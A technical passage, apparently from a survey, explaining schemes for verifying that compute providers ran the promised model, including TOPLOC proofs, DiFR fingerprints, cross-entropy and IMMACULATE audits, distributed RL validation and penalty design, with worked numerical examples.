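To compare two runs, the checker needs both the values and their positions. A position among 131,072 takes 17 bits and a BF16 value takes 16, so 128 pairs would need 528 bytes. TOPLOC roughly halves this by storing a polynomial that passes through all the points, with the position as *x* and the value as *y*. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points with different positions, so only its 128 coefficients need to be stored.

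In ordinary arithmetic the coefficients would be unwieldy fractions, and rounding them would introduce errors into the values. TOPLOC therefore works modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Every result is then a whole number smaller than the prime, and division needs no rounding.

In a toy version modulo 11, suppose the three largest activations are at positions 2, 5 and 7 and have the values 4, 1 and 3.

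1. Start with a constant that is right at position 2: P(x) = 4.
2. Add a multiple of (x − 2), which is zero at position 2 and so leaves that value alone. At position 5, 4 + 3a must equal 1, so a = −1.
3. Add a multiple of (x − 2)(x − 5), which is zero at both earlier positions. At position 7, 4 − 5 + 10b must equal 3, so 10b = 4. Modulo 11, 10 is the same as −1, so b = −4, which is the same as 7.
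4. Multiply everything out to get 7x² − 50x + 76. Modulo 11, this is 7x² + 5x + 10.

The provider sends the coefficients 7, 5 and 10. Evaluating the polynomial at 2 gives 48, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Evaluating it at 5 gives 210, with remainder 1, and at 7 gives 388, with remainder 3.

If rounding had made the last value 4 instead of 3, the polynomial would have been 6x² + x, with coefficients 6, 1 and 0. Changing one activation by one unit changes all three coefficients, so comparing the stored bytes directly would be no better than comparing hashes. The checker has to evaluate the polynomial at positions 2, 5 and 7, which recovers the values 4, 1 and 4.

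Real proofs need a much larger prime. When the 16 bits of a finite BF16 number are read as a whole number, the result is at most 65,407. The example proofs in the library that Ong and colleagues released begin with 65,497, a prime just above that limit. Because this prime is below 65,536, each coefficient fits in two bytes.

There are twice as many positions as remainders modulo 65,497, so some positions share a remainder. Positions 3 and 65,500, for example, both leave 3, and a polynomial can't have two different values at one point. If the 128 positions were random, about 6% of groups would contain such a clash. Each proof starts with its own two-byte modulus, so the provider can lower the modulus used for the positions until all 128 remainders differ.

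The proofs take 258 bytes per 32 tokens (2 for the modulus and 256 for the coefficients), or about 8 bytes per token. Storing the activations for those 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes. For 100,000 long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, the proofs take up about 3.3 gigabytes, while the last-layer activations would fill 6.7 terabytes. Another proof can cover the prompt.

### Comparing exponents and mantissas

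The checker has the prompt, the answer and the proofs, and proceeds as follows.

1. It feeds the prompt and the answer through the model in one prefill pass and keeps the last layer's activations.
2. For each group of 32 tokens, it finds its own 128 largest activations.
3. It evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions, which gives the provider's values.
4. It counts the positions where the two exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it takes the gap between the two mantissas, which in BF16 are whole numbers from 0 to 127, and computes the mean and the median of these gaps.
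5. It rejects the group if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean gap is greater than 10, or if the median gap is greater than 8. These are the thresholds for BF16.

The polynomial gives an arbitrary number at any position outside the provider's 128. In the toy example, a checker whose third-largest activation was at position 9 would get P(9) = 6, which is unrelated to any activation. In a real proof, such a number has the right exponent only about once in 256 times. A position that only the checker selected therefore almost always counts as a mismatched exponent, so the checker doesn't need the provider's list of positions.

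The median threshold limits the gap at a typical position, while the mean is also sensitive to a few large gaps. One step of a BF16 mantissa is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the number, so a mean gap of 10 is a difference of roughly 4–8%. In a small test in the library's documentation, Ong and colleagues multiply every activation by 1.01 and check the result against the original proofs. All the exponents still match, and the mean gaps are between 1 and 2.

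Multiplying the numbers by 1.04 would probably pass the check too. About 7 of the 128 numbers would cross a power of two and change exponent, and the mean and median gaps among the others would both be around 7. The check therefore accepts much larger differences than TAO measured between GPUs in FP32, though a single rounding to BF16 can move a number by 0.4%.

### How honest runs behave

Ong and colleagues tested the thresholds by generating answers on one setup and checking them on another. The setups varied in GPU (A100 or RTX 4090), attention kernel, and whether the model ran on one GPU or was split across several with tensor parallelism. In honest runs, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed, ten fewer than the threshold. The team reported no false alarms in these tests.

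The typical and worst cases differ greatly. In the test with long answers, 99.5% of exponents still matched at the 2,048th token, or less than one mismatch per 128. If mismatches occurred independently at that rate, a group with 28 of them would essentially never occur. A few groups must therefore be much noisier than the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how much margin the threshold needs.

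Swaps at the cut-off probably account for some of this. BF16 has only 128 values between 8 and 16, so several activations can tie for 128th place, and a tiny difference determines which of them each party selects. Each swapped position then counts as a mismatch even though no activation has changed by more than a rounding step.

TOPLOC uses the same thresholds for every model. Karvonen and colleagues criticise this choice because the thresholds must then accommodate the noisiest model. They found the thresholds too loose to catch small deviations such as quantization.

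### The cost of checking

Ong and colleagues report that checking can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference, while Karvonen and colleagues estimate that prefill is only 3–5 times faster than decoding. The two groups probably assumed different providers. Decoding leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused when the GPU serves one request at a time, and much less when it serves many together. A checker that processes whole answers in parallel therefore has the largest speed advantage over a provider that uses small batches. Prime Intellect reports that in its large 2025 run on mixed hardware, checking took a median of about 25 times less computation than inference. At that ratio, checking one answer in ten adds 0.4% to the total computation.

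Prefill saves the checker time but not memory. The checker still has to load the whole model, so a customer with a laptop can't check an answer from a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Random projections

TOPLOC leaves out 99.9% of the activations in each group. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced together with their token-based check, instead mixes all of a token's activations into a few numbers. The provider and the checker generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed. The matrix has *k* rows and D columns, where D is the number of activations per token and *k* is much smaller, such as 8. Its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If *a* is the provider's list of activations and *â* the checker's, the fingerprints are

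*f* = P*a* and *f̂* = P*â*

and the score is the Euclidean distance between them: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

A small example with D = 4 and *k* = 2 uses the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½).

| Run | Activations | Fingerprint | Distance between activations | Distance between fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 3.00, 1.00, −2.00, 0.50 | 1.25, −0.25 | – | – |
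| Honest provider | 3.02, 1.01, −2.01, 0.50 | 1.26, −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.01 |
| Different model | 2.60, 0.80, −2.30, 0.90 | 1.00, −0.70 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The projection is linear, so P*a* − P*â* equals P(*a* − *â*), and the score depends only on the difference between the two runs. A random projection treats all directions alike, so on average it scales every squared distance by the same factor, *k*/D, which is one half in the example. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) makes this precise for many vectors at once.

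Individual distances still vary around that average. The typical relative error of the squared distance is about √(2/*k*), which is 100% for *k* = 2, 50% for *k* = 8 and 25% for *k* = 32. This error matters little when a cheaper model's activations are many times further from the reference than an honest run's, but it matters more for small deviations, for which Karvonen and colleagues average the scores of several tokens.

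The checker calibrates Activation-DiFR's threshold for each model from the scores of honest runs. Either party can save bandwidth by lowering *k* or by recording only every few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues varied both settings and measured how many bytes per token each scheme needed to recognise an FP8 cache with the same reliability. On the 8-billion-parameter models, Activation-DiFR needed well under 1 byte per token. The hardest case was the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with a provider on an A100 and a checker on an H200, where Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of both schemes, so TOPLOC's own thresholds did not put it at a disadvantage.

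The provider has to know P to compute its fingerprint, whereas VeriAttn's trusted environment keeps its random vector secret. Any change to the activations that P maps to zero does not change the fingerprint, and with D = 4,096 and *k* = 8 there are 4,088 independent directions for such changes. A provider that runs a model that needs less compute does not control the direction of its errors, so only a provider that alters activations deliberately can exploit this weakness.

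Karvonen and colleagues also describe LOGIC, a 2025 design that records outputs instead of hidden activations. The provider stores the 20 highest log probabilities at sampled positions, and the checker replays the computation and compares its own values with the stored ones.

### Commitments without a rerun

All these schemes require the checker to run the model. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a powerful GPU and that TOPLOC compromises privacy by exposing internal states of the model. In their scheme, the provider commits to its activations in a form that a checker can query without a GPU.

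The commitment uses a polynomial, as TOPLOC does, but for a different purpose. In the simplest version, the provider finds a polynomial *f* that passes through its activations and publishes a short value that binds it to *f*. When the checker asks for the activation at point ω, the provider returns a number *y* and must prove that *f*(ω) = *y*. This holds exactly when *f*(x) − *y* is divisible by x − ω, so the provider also sends a commitment to the quotient *q*. The checker then tests whether *f*(τ) − *y* = *q*(τ)(τ − ω) at a point τ, using only the commitments. A trusted party chooses τ once, at the start, and must keep it secret.

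Finding a polynomial through a long list of numbers is slow, so Baser and colleagues arrange the activations in a grid and use polynomials in several variables. For 4,096 numbers, a 64 by 64 grid cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. They organise the commitments in a "Terkle tree", a Merkle tree whose nodes are polynomial commitments instead of hashes. The checker concentrates its queries on the layers that a scoring rule ranks as most important to the output. For LLaMA 2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's inference time, and checking took 0.12% of inference time.

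An exact check doesn't penalize an honest provider here, because it compares the provider's numbers with the provider's own commitment, so rounding differences between machines don't affect the result. For the same reason, the check shows that the provider hasn't changed its numbers since committing, but not that the right model produced them, as Baser and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantee against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on which layers the checker happens to query.

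### Use in distributed reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect has used TOPLOC in public runs where strangers supplied GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outside contributors generated the attempts, called rollouts, in BF16, while Prime Intellect trained the model on its own trusted cluster. Generation suits outsiders because it needs little communication and takes up most of the computation, about 4.5 times as much as training in these runs.

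For every rollout, the contributor's software recorded the final activations and built a TOPLOC proof every 32 tokens. It did this on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, which reduced throughput by about 1%. Trusted validators then checked a random subset of the submitted files, typically within a minute. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), accepted files went to the trainer, and a contributor who submitted an invalid file lost its place in the pool and paid a penalty, known as slashing. The side that requested the work also checked it and decided whether it was valid, and there was no dispute game.

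The run combined tolerant and exact comparisons. Contributors had to download new weights after each training step. Their software checked that the files matched a SHA-256 hash exactly, because copying a file involves no rounding.

Matching activations don't show that the required model generated the text, and fast prefill makes this gap easy to exploit. If one prefill pass through that model takes a twenty-fifth of the time of normal generation, a contributor can generate text with a small model and produce valid proofs for it in only that much extra time. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added several other checks.

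- The probabilities that the correct model assigns to the chosen tokens should cluster near 1. Text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0.
- An answer must either reach the maximum length or end with the end-of-text token, and that token must have had a probability above 0.1. This stops contributors from cutting answers short to save work.
- A formula based on the contributor's address, the training step and its number of submissions determines which problems it gets. The validators repeat the draw, so nobody can pick easy problems.

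The rule about the end-of-text token will reject some honest answers. If the correct model gives that token a probability of 0.05 at some point, honest random sampling will choose it there one time in twenty, and the check will then reject the answer. This may be rare, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many rollouts failed each check, or how many of those rollouts were honest.

In June 2025, Prime Intellect began generating a dataset of reasoning examples with several models, including DeepSeek-R1, which is too large for most single machines. Groups of contributors shared such a model, with each machine running some of the layers and passing its activations to the next. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second version of TOPLOC for this setting. If the group's final output passes, every member gets its reward. If it fails, the validators replay the proofs stage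 by stage and penalise the first faulty machine. Prime Intellect doesn't specify whether each replay starts from the activations that the machine actually received. This determines whether a machine can be blamed for errors it inherited, as in the case of two providers sharing a model. The new version also checks the choice of tokens by making the random numbers used in sampling reproducible.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a run that used 1,253 GPUs, from consumer RTX 3090s to H200s, and produced four million samples. It gives a false-positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 slashes divided by four million samples. This calculation counts every slash as a mistake and every sample as one check. If the validators checked only a tenth of the samples, as they may well have done given the random sampling in the earlier run, the rate per check would be ten times higher.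 If some of the 37 slashes penalized real cheating, the rate would be lower.

The rate per contributor could be far higher. The 1,253 GPUs included 92 machines with eight GPUs each, which leaves 517 other GPUs, so there were at most 609 machines. If the 37 penalties fell on different machines, at least 6% of machines were penalised. The release doesn't show how the penalties were distributed. Prime Intellect reports no planted cheats, so the run can't be used to estimate how much fraud went undetected.

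## Spot checks that gather evidence over many tokens and jobs

One spot check rarely settles whether a provider is honest. A provider may pass because it cheated only on unchecked work, or fail through rounding alone even though it is honest. Many checks together can distinguish honest providers from dishonest ones if the checker knows how often an honest provider would fail.

### Hitting a false block

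A block is any unit of work the checker can rerun separately, such as a few layers of one answer or a few steps of a training run. If 5% of a provider's blocks are false and the checker reruns 60 random blocks, the chance of finding at least one false block is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Sampling is much worse at catching fraud confined to a single place. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to every chunk of a computation and then proves a few of them cryptographically. In a recorded run of Llama-2-70B, the provider committed to 163 chunks and proved five. If eight of the 163 (about 5%) had been false, five chosen at random would have included at least one false chunk 22% of the time. With only one false chunk, the chance would have been 3%, and the provider would have had to prove 155 chunks to raise it to 95%.

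If the provider put one false chunk in every job, the samples would have a 95% chance of hitting one within 97 jobs.

### How false alarms pile up

Suppose a check fails 1% of honest jobs and catches every fraudulent one. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are fraudulent, about 110 jobs fail the check, and about 100 of those are honest. A referee who fined every failure would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The rarer fraud is, the less likely a single failure is to indicate fraud.

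A checker can judge a provider on its whole record. Suppose it reruns 300 of the provider's blocks and makes an accusation only if at least 10 fail. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per block, about 3 of an honest provider's blocks fail, and the chance that 10 or more fail is roughly 0.1%. If 5% of a provider's blocks are false, about 18 fail, and the chance that 10 or more fail is nearly 99%.

This calculation assumes that honest failures are independent, but they often aren't. If an honest provider's GPU is missing from the calibration set and fails 6% of checks, its record will look just like the cheat's. More checks will only make its conviction more certain, because they average out random failures but don't correct a threshold that is wrong for the provider's hardware.

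The checker can keep a running score instead of fixing the number of checks in advance. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied after each check by how many times as likely the result is for the cheat as for an honest provider. In this example, the multiplier is 5.95 for a failure and 0.95 for a pass. The expected multiplier for an honest provider is exactly 1 (0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 0.95), so an honest provider's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The checker can therefore look at the score as often as it likes and accuse the provider once it reaches 20, with at most that risk of a false accusation. Two failures in the first 13 checks are enough to reach 20.

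*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a rule of this type on simulated providers that send 30% of requests to something other than the promised model. The rule needed about 28 queries on average to detect a different-sized model from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated model, and it caught both more than 99% of the time. When the only difference was a small change in sampling temperature, the rule flagged fewer than 1% of runs within 200 queries.

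### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to collect evidence from an answer's tokens, so the provider doesn't need to compute or send fingerprints. The provider and the checker must use the same seed, the starting value of a random number generator, so that both draw the same random numbers.

The Gumbel-max trick adds Gumbel noise to each token's logit. The noise is *g* = −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. Before adding the noise, the software multiplies it by the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the output is. The trick picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

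The checker feeds the provider's text through its own copy of the model, adds the same noise to its own logits and finds the token it would have picked. The provider's token then gets the score

δ = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

where both totals come from the checker's run. If the two sides agree, δ is 0.

Here is one token worked by hand, with T = 1 and three candidates.

| Candidate | Checker's logit | *u* | Gumbel noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
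|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.00 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 8.37 | 0.13 |
| B | 7.00 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 8.50 | 0 |
| C | 6.00 | 0.1 | −0.83 | 5.17 | 3.33 |

The checker would have picked B, although A has the highest logit. If the provider claims A, a small numerical difference could be the reason. For example, if the provider's logits for A and B were 8.08 and 6.92, its totals would be 8.45 and 8.42, and A would win. If the provider claims C, its logits would have to differ from the checker's by more than 3 in total, which is far too much for rounding to explain.

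#### Clipping and averaging

Providers usually restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. The reference setup allowed only the top 50 (top-k) and, within those, the smallest group holding 95% of the probability (top-p). If a rounding difference puts the provider's token just outside the checker's group, the token's score is infinite. This happened to 0.11% of tokens when an honest provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100. One such token would make a whole batch's average infinite, so Token-DiFR clips every score at a maximum before averaging.

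Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, of which 980 match, 19 score 0.13 and one falls outside the group. With a cap of 4, the average is 0.0065, and the clipped token contributes more than 60% of it, so the choice of cap matters a lot. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs, and found that a good choice could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five. The 99.9th percentile generally worked well for quantization, and the 99.999th was better for rare bugs.

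#### The experiments

The team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 conversation prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They report about a million tokens per configuration, though the totals in their score tables range from 0.38 to 0.81 million. Besides the honest setups and the two lower-precision ones described earlier, they ran the models at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and with the wrong seed. They also simulated a bug that picks a token at random from the top 2 or the top 32 once every hundred tokens.

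They used half the tokens to train a simple classifier on batch averages and tested it on the other half. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random dishonest batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A stricter version counts only thresholds at which under 1% of honest batches fail, scaled so that 0.5 still means guessing.

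The match rate of over 98% between honest setups varied by model. It was about 99% for the two smaller models, while for Qwen3-30B-A3B it ranged from 99.9% on the reference GPU to 97% on an A100 and 95% with HuggingFace's software. Dishonest setups also matched on most tokens, at 92–93% with 4-bit weights and 96–97% with an FP8 cache. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens matched, because at most positions one token is almost certain. Token-DiFR needs many tokens because only the few mismatches help distinguish honest setups from dishonest ones.

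The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The strict AUC is in brackets.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.79) | 0.83 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.50) |
| 300 | 0.999 (0.98) | 0.92 (0.59) | 0.56 (0.50) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.98 (0.72) | 0.62 (0.50) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.998 (0.93) | 0.70 (0.50) |
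| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.00) | 1.000 (1.00) | 0.77 (0.50) |

The headline result, detection of 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, uses the ordinary AUC. A checker who can tolerate at most 1% false alarms needs about 1,000 tokens for the same reliability. Karvonen and colleagues say that an FP8 cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, but on this model the strict AUC was only 0.93 at 3,000. Their activation fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens because it measures a difference even where the tokens match.

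These counts may be optimistic for one long answer. Each test batch mixed random tokens from many answers, whereas neighbouring tokens in one answer may deviate together and so provide less independent evidence. Also, because a batch score covers the whole batch, it can show that a provider's work is off specification without showing which customer got the bad answer.

#### When honest hardware is noisier than the fault

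Token-DiFR failed to detect the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest pool included both A100s and H200s. Raising the temperature to 1.1 makes the noise 10% larger, which changes the chosen token only when the top candidates have close scores. Outputs at the wrong temperature still matched the checker's token 99% of the time, compared with 97% for an honest provider on an A100, and the honest provider also had the worse average score.

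A few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change when the checker used the same GPU type and software as the provider. Including the HuggingFace runs in the honest pool made even the FP8 cache difficult to detect. Four-bit weights and wrong seeds were easy to detect in every pool.

Averaging is also poor at finding rare faults. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not detect the simulated bug that chose between the top two tokens. Karvonen and colleagues then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, so that only the largest deviations counted, and the AUC reached 1.0 with 10,000 tokens. They recommend running several such scores side by side. Each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm, so the checker has to tighten the individual thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%.

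A provider saves nothing by raising the temperature, so failing to detect this matters less for fraud than for quality control. Failing to detect the FP8 cache is more serious, because a provider could save money by using one.

### Cross-entropy, which needs no seed

If the provider won't share its seeds, the checker can still compute how likely each token was. The cross-entropy of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the checker's model gives it. In the worked example, softmax gives A, B and C probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so their cross-entropies are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. A has the lowest cross-entropy, although an honest provider with that seed would normally have picked B. The checker can therefore use cross-entropy only to test whether the tokens are about as surprising on average as the right model's tokens would be.

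A degraded model tends to produce tokens to which the proper model assigns lower probability, which raises their cross-entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, average cross-entropy was about 0.51 in honest runs, 0.53 with an FP8 cache and 0.56 with 4-bit weights. These gaps are small compared with the variation between tokens, and detecting faults such as quantization took roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR. The average also depends on the text. A list of consecutive numbers is much more predictable than a list of random ones, so its cross-entropy is lower even when the provider is honest.

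A provider can also cancel the increase in cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes it choose likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.96 with the FP8 cache and 0.89 with 4-bit weights. Detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR stayed accurate. On Llama, the 4-bit average fell below the honest average, to 0.46, so a check that also flagged unusually low values might have caught it. However, the provider could avoid that check by choosing a temperature between 0.89 and 1 that gives the honest average. Token-DiFR's checker adds noise at the agreed temperature, so a provider using a different temperature diverges further from the checker's results. On the same 4-bit model, lowering the temperature raised the average Token-DiFR score from 0.04 to 0.05.

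Cross-entropy detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A higher temperature shifts probability towards unlikely tokens, which directly raises the average surprise that cross-entropy measures.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the BF16 reference and an FP8 cache, and Silicon Flow's were close to the FP8 precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their deviation and is unrelated to lower-precision arithmetic. A provider can also easily evade such an audit by running the proper model for zero-temperature requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

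Audits that pass their own tests can still raise frequent false alarms on live services. *API-TAIL* (2026), which also uses the likelihood of the provider's tokens, compares several audits on 17 ordinary services running a Qwen model and 9 running a Gemma model. Each audit kept its worst false-alarm rate below 10%, the limit for a valid audit. If the rate were close to 10% on all 26 services, auditing each service once would accuse two or three honest providers.

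### Auditing a model the checker can't see

Token-DiFR and cross-entropy both require the checker to run the model, which is impossible if the weights are secret. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the provider prove the result of the comparison for a small random sample of requests.

1. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model.
2. For every request, it records the logits behind each discrete choice, such as picking a token or routing a token to an expert. It sends a hash of these records with the answer.
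3. An auditor sends requests that look like those of any other customer. After receiving an answer, it reveals itself and demands a proof.
4. A program inside a trusted execution environment reruns the request in FP32 with the committed model. It makes the same discrete choices as the provider did, so the two runs can't diverge into different texts.
5. The program measures the distance between the two sets of logits at every choice and releases only the distribution of these distances, which keeps the weights secret.

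One measure of distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the provider's run gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% and the reference gives them 55%, 36% and 9%, the distance is half of 5 + 6 + 1 percentage points, or 0.06. The auditor computes the share of steps in an answer whose distance exceeds one threshold and flags the answer if that share exceeds a second threshold. To save space, the provider can record only which tokens or experts ranked highest. The distance is then the smallest change to the reference logits that would put the same tokens or experts at the top.

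Guo and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The table shows the share of steps with a distance above 0.1.

| Model | Honest BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (8B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (14B) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | not tested |

The distributions are far apart, but a single answer has a limited number of steps. With strict thresholds, the check flagged 1.3–10.3% of FP8 answers, depending on the model and question set, and 42–99% of answers from a smaller model. The paper also proves that billing for tokens the model never generated is a special case of model substitution, but it doesn't test whether the check catches such billing.

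#### Why a 1% detection rate can be enough

A check that misses most dishonest answers can still catch a provider that cheats repeatedly, as long as it almost never flags honest work. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the check flags 1% of the dishonest answers and none of the honest ones. Each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging a dishonest answer, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one flag.

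To allow for false alarms, Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day and reject a provider only when at least four answers fail that day. The cheating provider fails three audits a day on average and at least four on about 35% of days, so its chance of going a month without rejection is around 2 in a million. An honest provider with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of rejection on any given day.

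That false-alarm rate is an estimate from a fitted curve. Guo and colleagues tested a few thousand honest answers and the check flagged none, which rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. To estimate the lower rate, they fitted the curve to the tail of the honest distribution using extreme value theory, which models rare large values. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, an honest provider would have a 9% chance of at least one rejection in a year. At 1 in 1,000, it would fail as many audits as the cheat in the example, and an auditor couldn't tell them apart by counting flags. The method therefore depends on the far tail of the honest distribution, where there is almost no data.

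#### Overhead and disguised audits

Recording and committing to the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% on the two dense models and by 0.9–1.0% on the two mixture-of-experts models. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. Guo and colleagues treat the proving time as negligible because they assume the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000, but a smaller service needs just as many audits. At 400 times the inference time, 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 million ordinary requests. That adds about 0.1% for a service with a billion requests a day, but for one with a million a day, the proofs would take longer than all the inference.

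The scheme also assumes that the provider can't recognise an audit before answering. Questions from public test sets, like those in the experiments, would be easy to spot. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers this problem for relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a model. A relay might recognise some of the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model, leaving evidence of substitution in just a few prompts.

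It tests each prompt separately and combines the results with the Cauchy combination test, which gives extreme results a lot of weight. Each prompt yields a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the relay were honest. If nine prompts give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.01, so the nine masked prompts don't hide the evidence from the tenth. If the relay recognises every prompt, no way of combining the results will help.

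### How large the penalty must be

As noted earlier, TAO's penalty S deters cheating only if it exceeds the saving, C − C′, divided by the gap between the chance of catching a fraud and the false-alarm rate ε₂. Yao and colleagues work out the chance of catching a fraud from the share of jobs that the system audits at random, φ, the share that volunteers check, φ′, and the missed-fraud rate ε₁. Written out, the condition is

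S > (C − C′) / ((φ + φ′)(1 − ε₁) − ε₂)

Suppose an honest job costs 1 and cheating saves 0.6. The system audits 5% of jobs, there are no volunteers, 2% of audited frauds pass and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. The penalty must then exceed 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.98 − 0.001), or 12.5 times the cost of an honest job, and the provider's deposit must be at least as large as the penalty. If every job needs its own deposit, a provider with 1,000 jobs inside the challenge window has to lock up more than the cost of 12,500 honest jobs.

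Volunteers are unlikely to reduce this by much. A volunteer who wins a dispute gets a share of the penalty, and Yao and colleagues require that share to cover the cost of checking a fraudulent job. But volunteers don't know in advance which jobs are fraudulent. If rerunning a job costs 1 and the winner gets half of a 12.5 penalty, checking random jobs pays only when more than 16% of them are fraudulent. Below that rate, volunteers lose money and stop checking, so deterrence has to come mainly from the random audits.

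#### False alarms when audits are rare

The condition subtracts ε₂ in full however few jobs the system audits. This treats every honest job as if it ran the risk of a false alarm, when only a checked job can fail a check. Yao and colleagues measured their false alarms by running the check on every honest input, so their figure is a rate per check. If ε₂ has that meaning, an honest provider's expected fine per job is (φ + φ′)ε₂S, and the condition becomes

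S > (C − C′) / ((φ + φ′)(1 − ε₁ − ε₂))

The table compares the two versions, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Jobs audited | Minimum penalty, published condition | Minimum penalty, false alarms only on audited jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 68 | 61 |
| 0.2% | 625 | 306 |
| 0.1% | none is enough | 613 |

The difference hardly matters at a 5% audit rate. But once the audit rate falls to about the false-alarm rate, the published condition implies that honest providers would be fined as often as cheaters, so no penalty could deter cheating. In the corrected version, deterrence remains possible however rare audits are, and the required penalty is inversely proportional to the audit rate, so halving the rate doubles the penalty. The published formula is correct if ε₂ is the chance that any given honest job is fined, but then ε₂ must fall with the audit rate.

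Very large penalties are hard on honest providers even when the average loss is small. With 0.1% of jobs audited and a penalty of 613, an honest provider loses about 0.0006 per job on average. But over a million jobs it can expect one false alarm, which costs as much as 613 jobs. A large provider can absorb that loss, but it might bankrupt a small one.

TAO's fines also apply to single jobs. Token-DiFR needs thousands of tokens to detect an FP8 cache, and IMMACULATE needs thousands of audits. A referee who relied on Token-DiFR or IMMACULATE would have to fine the provider for its record over many jobs and hold the deposit until the checker had collected enough evidence.

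## Checking training runs against a distance threshold

Most of the checks described so far apply to inference, where the model's weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights at every step. The model processes a batch of examples and a loss function scores its errors. A backward pass through the layers then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest such rule, stochastic gradient descent, is

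Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η × gₜ

where Wₜ is the list of weights after *t* steps, gₜ is the gradient and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step.

A rounding difference in one training step changes the weights that the next step starts from, so the next gradient differs too, even if both parties use the same batch. Step 1,000 is therefore affected by differences from all 999 steps before it, whereas an error during inference on a fixed text can pass through each layer at most once.

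Suppose each step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by 1.01. The difference grows to about 1.1 times its original size after 10 steps and about 21,000 times after 1,000. If each step also adds a new rounding error of size ψ, these errors accumulate to about 10ψ after 10 steps and 2.1 million ψ after 1,000. The real factor depends on the model, the learning rate and the stage of training, but even a factor slightly above 1 matters because most runs have many thousands of steps.

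Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and random seed, using deterministic algorithms, and the runs still diverged. They add that models trained on different GPU types can have similar overall accuracy but give very different individual predictions, so a checker can't require an honest rerun to reproduce either the final weights or the individual predictions.

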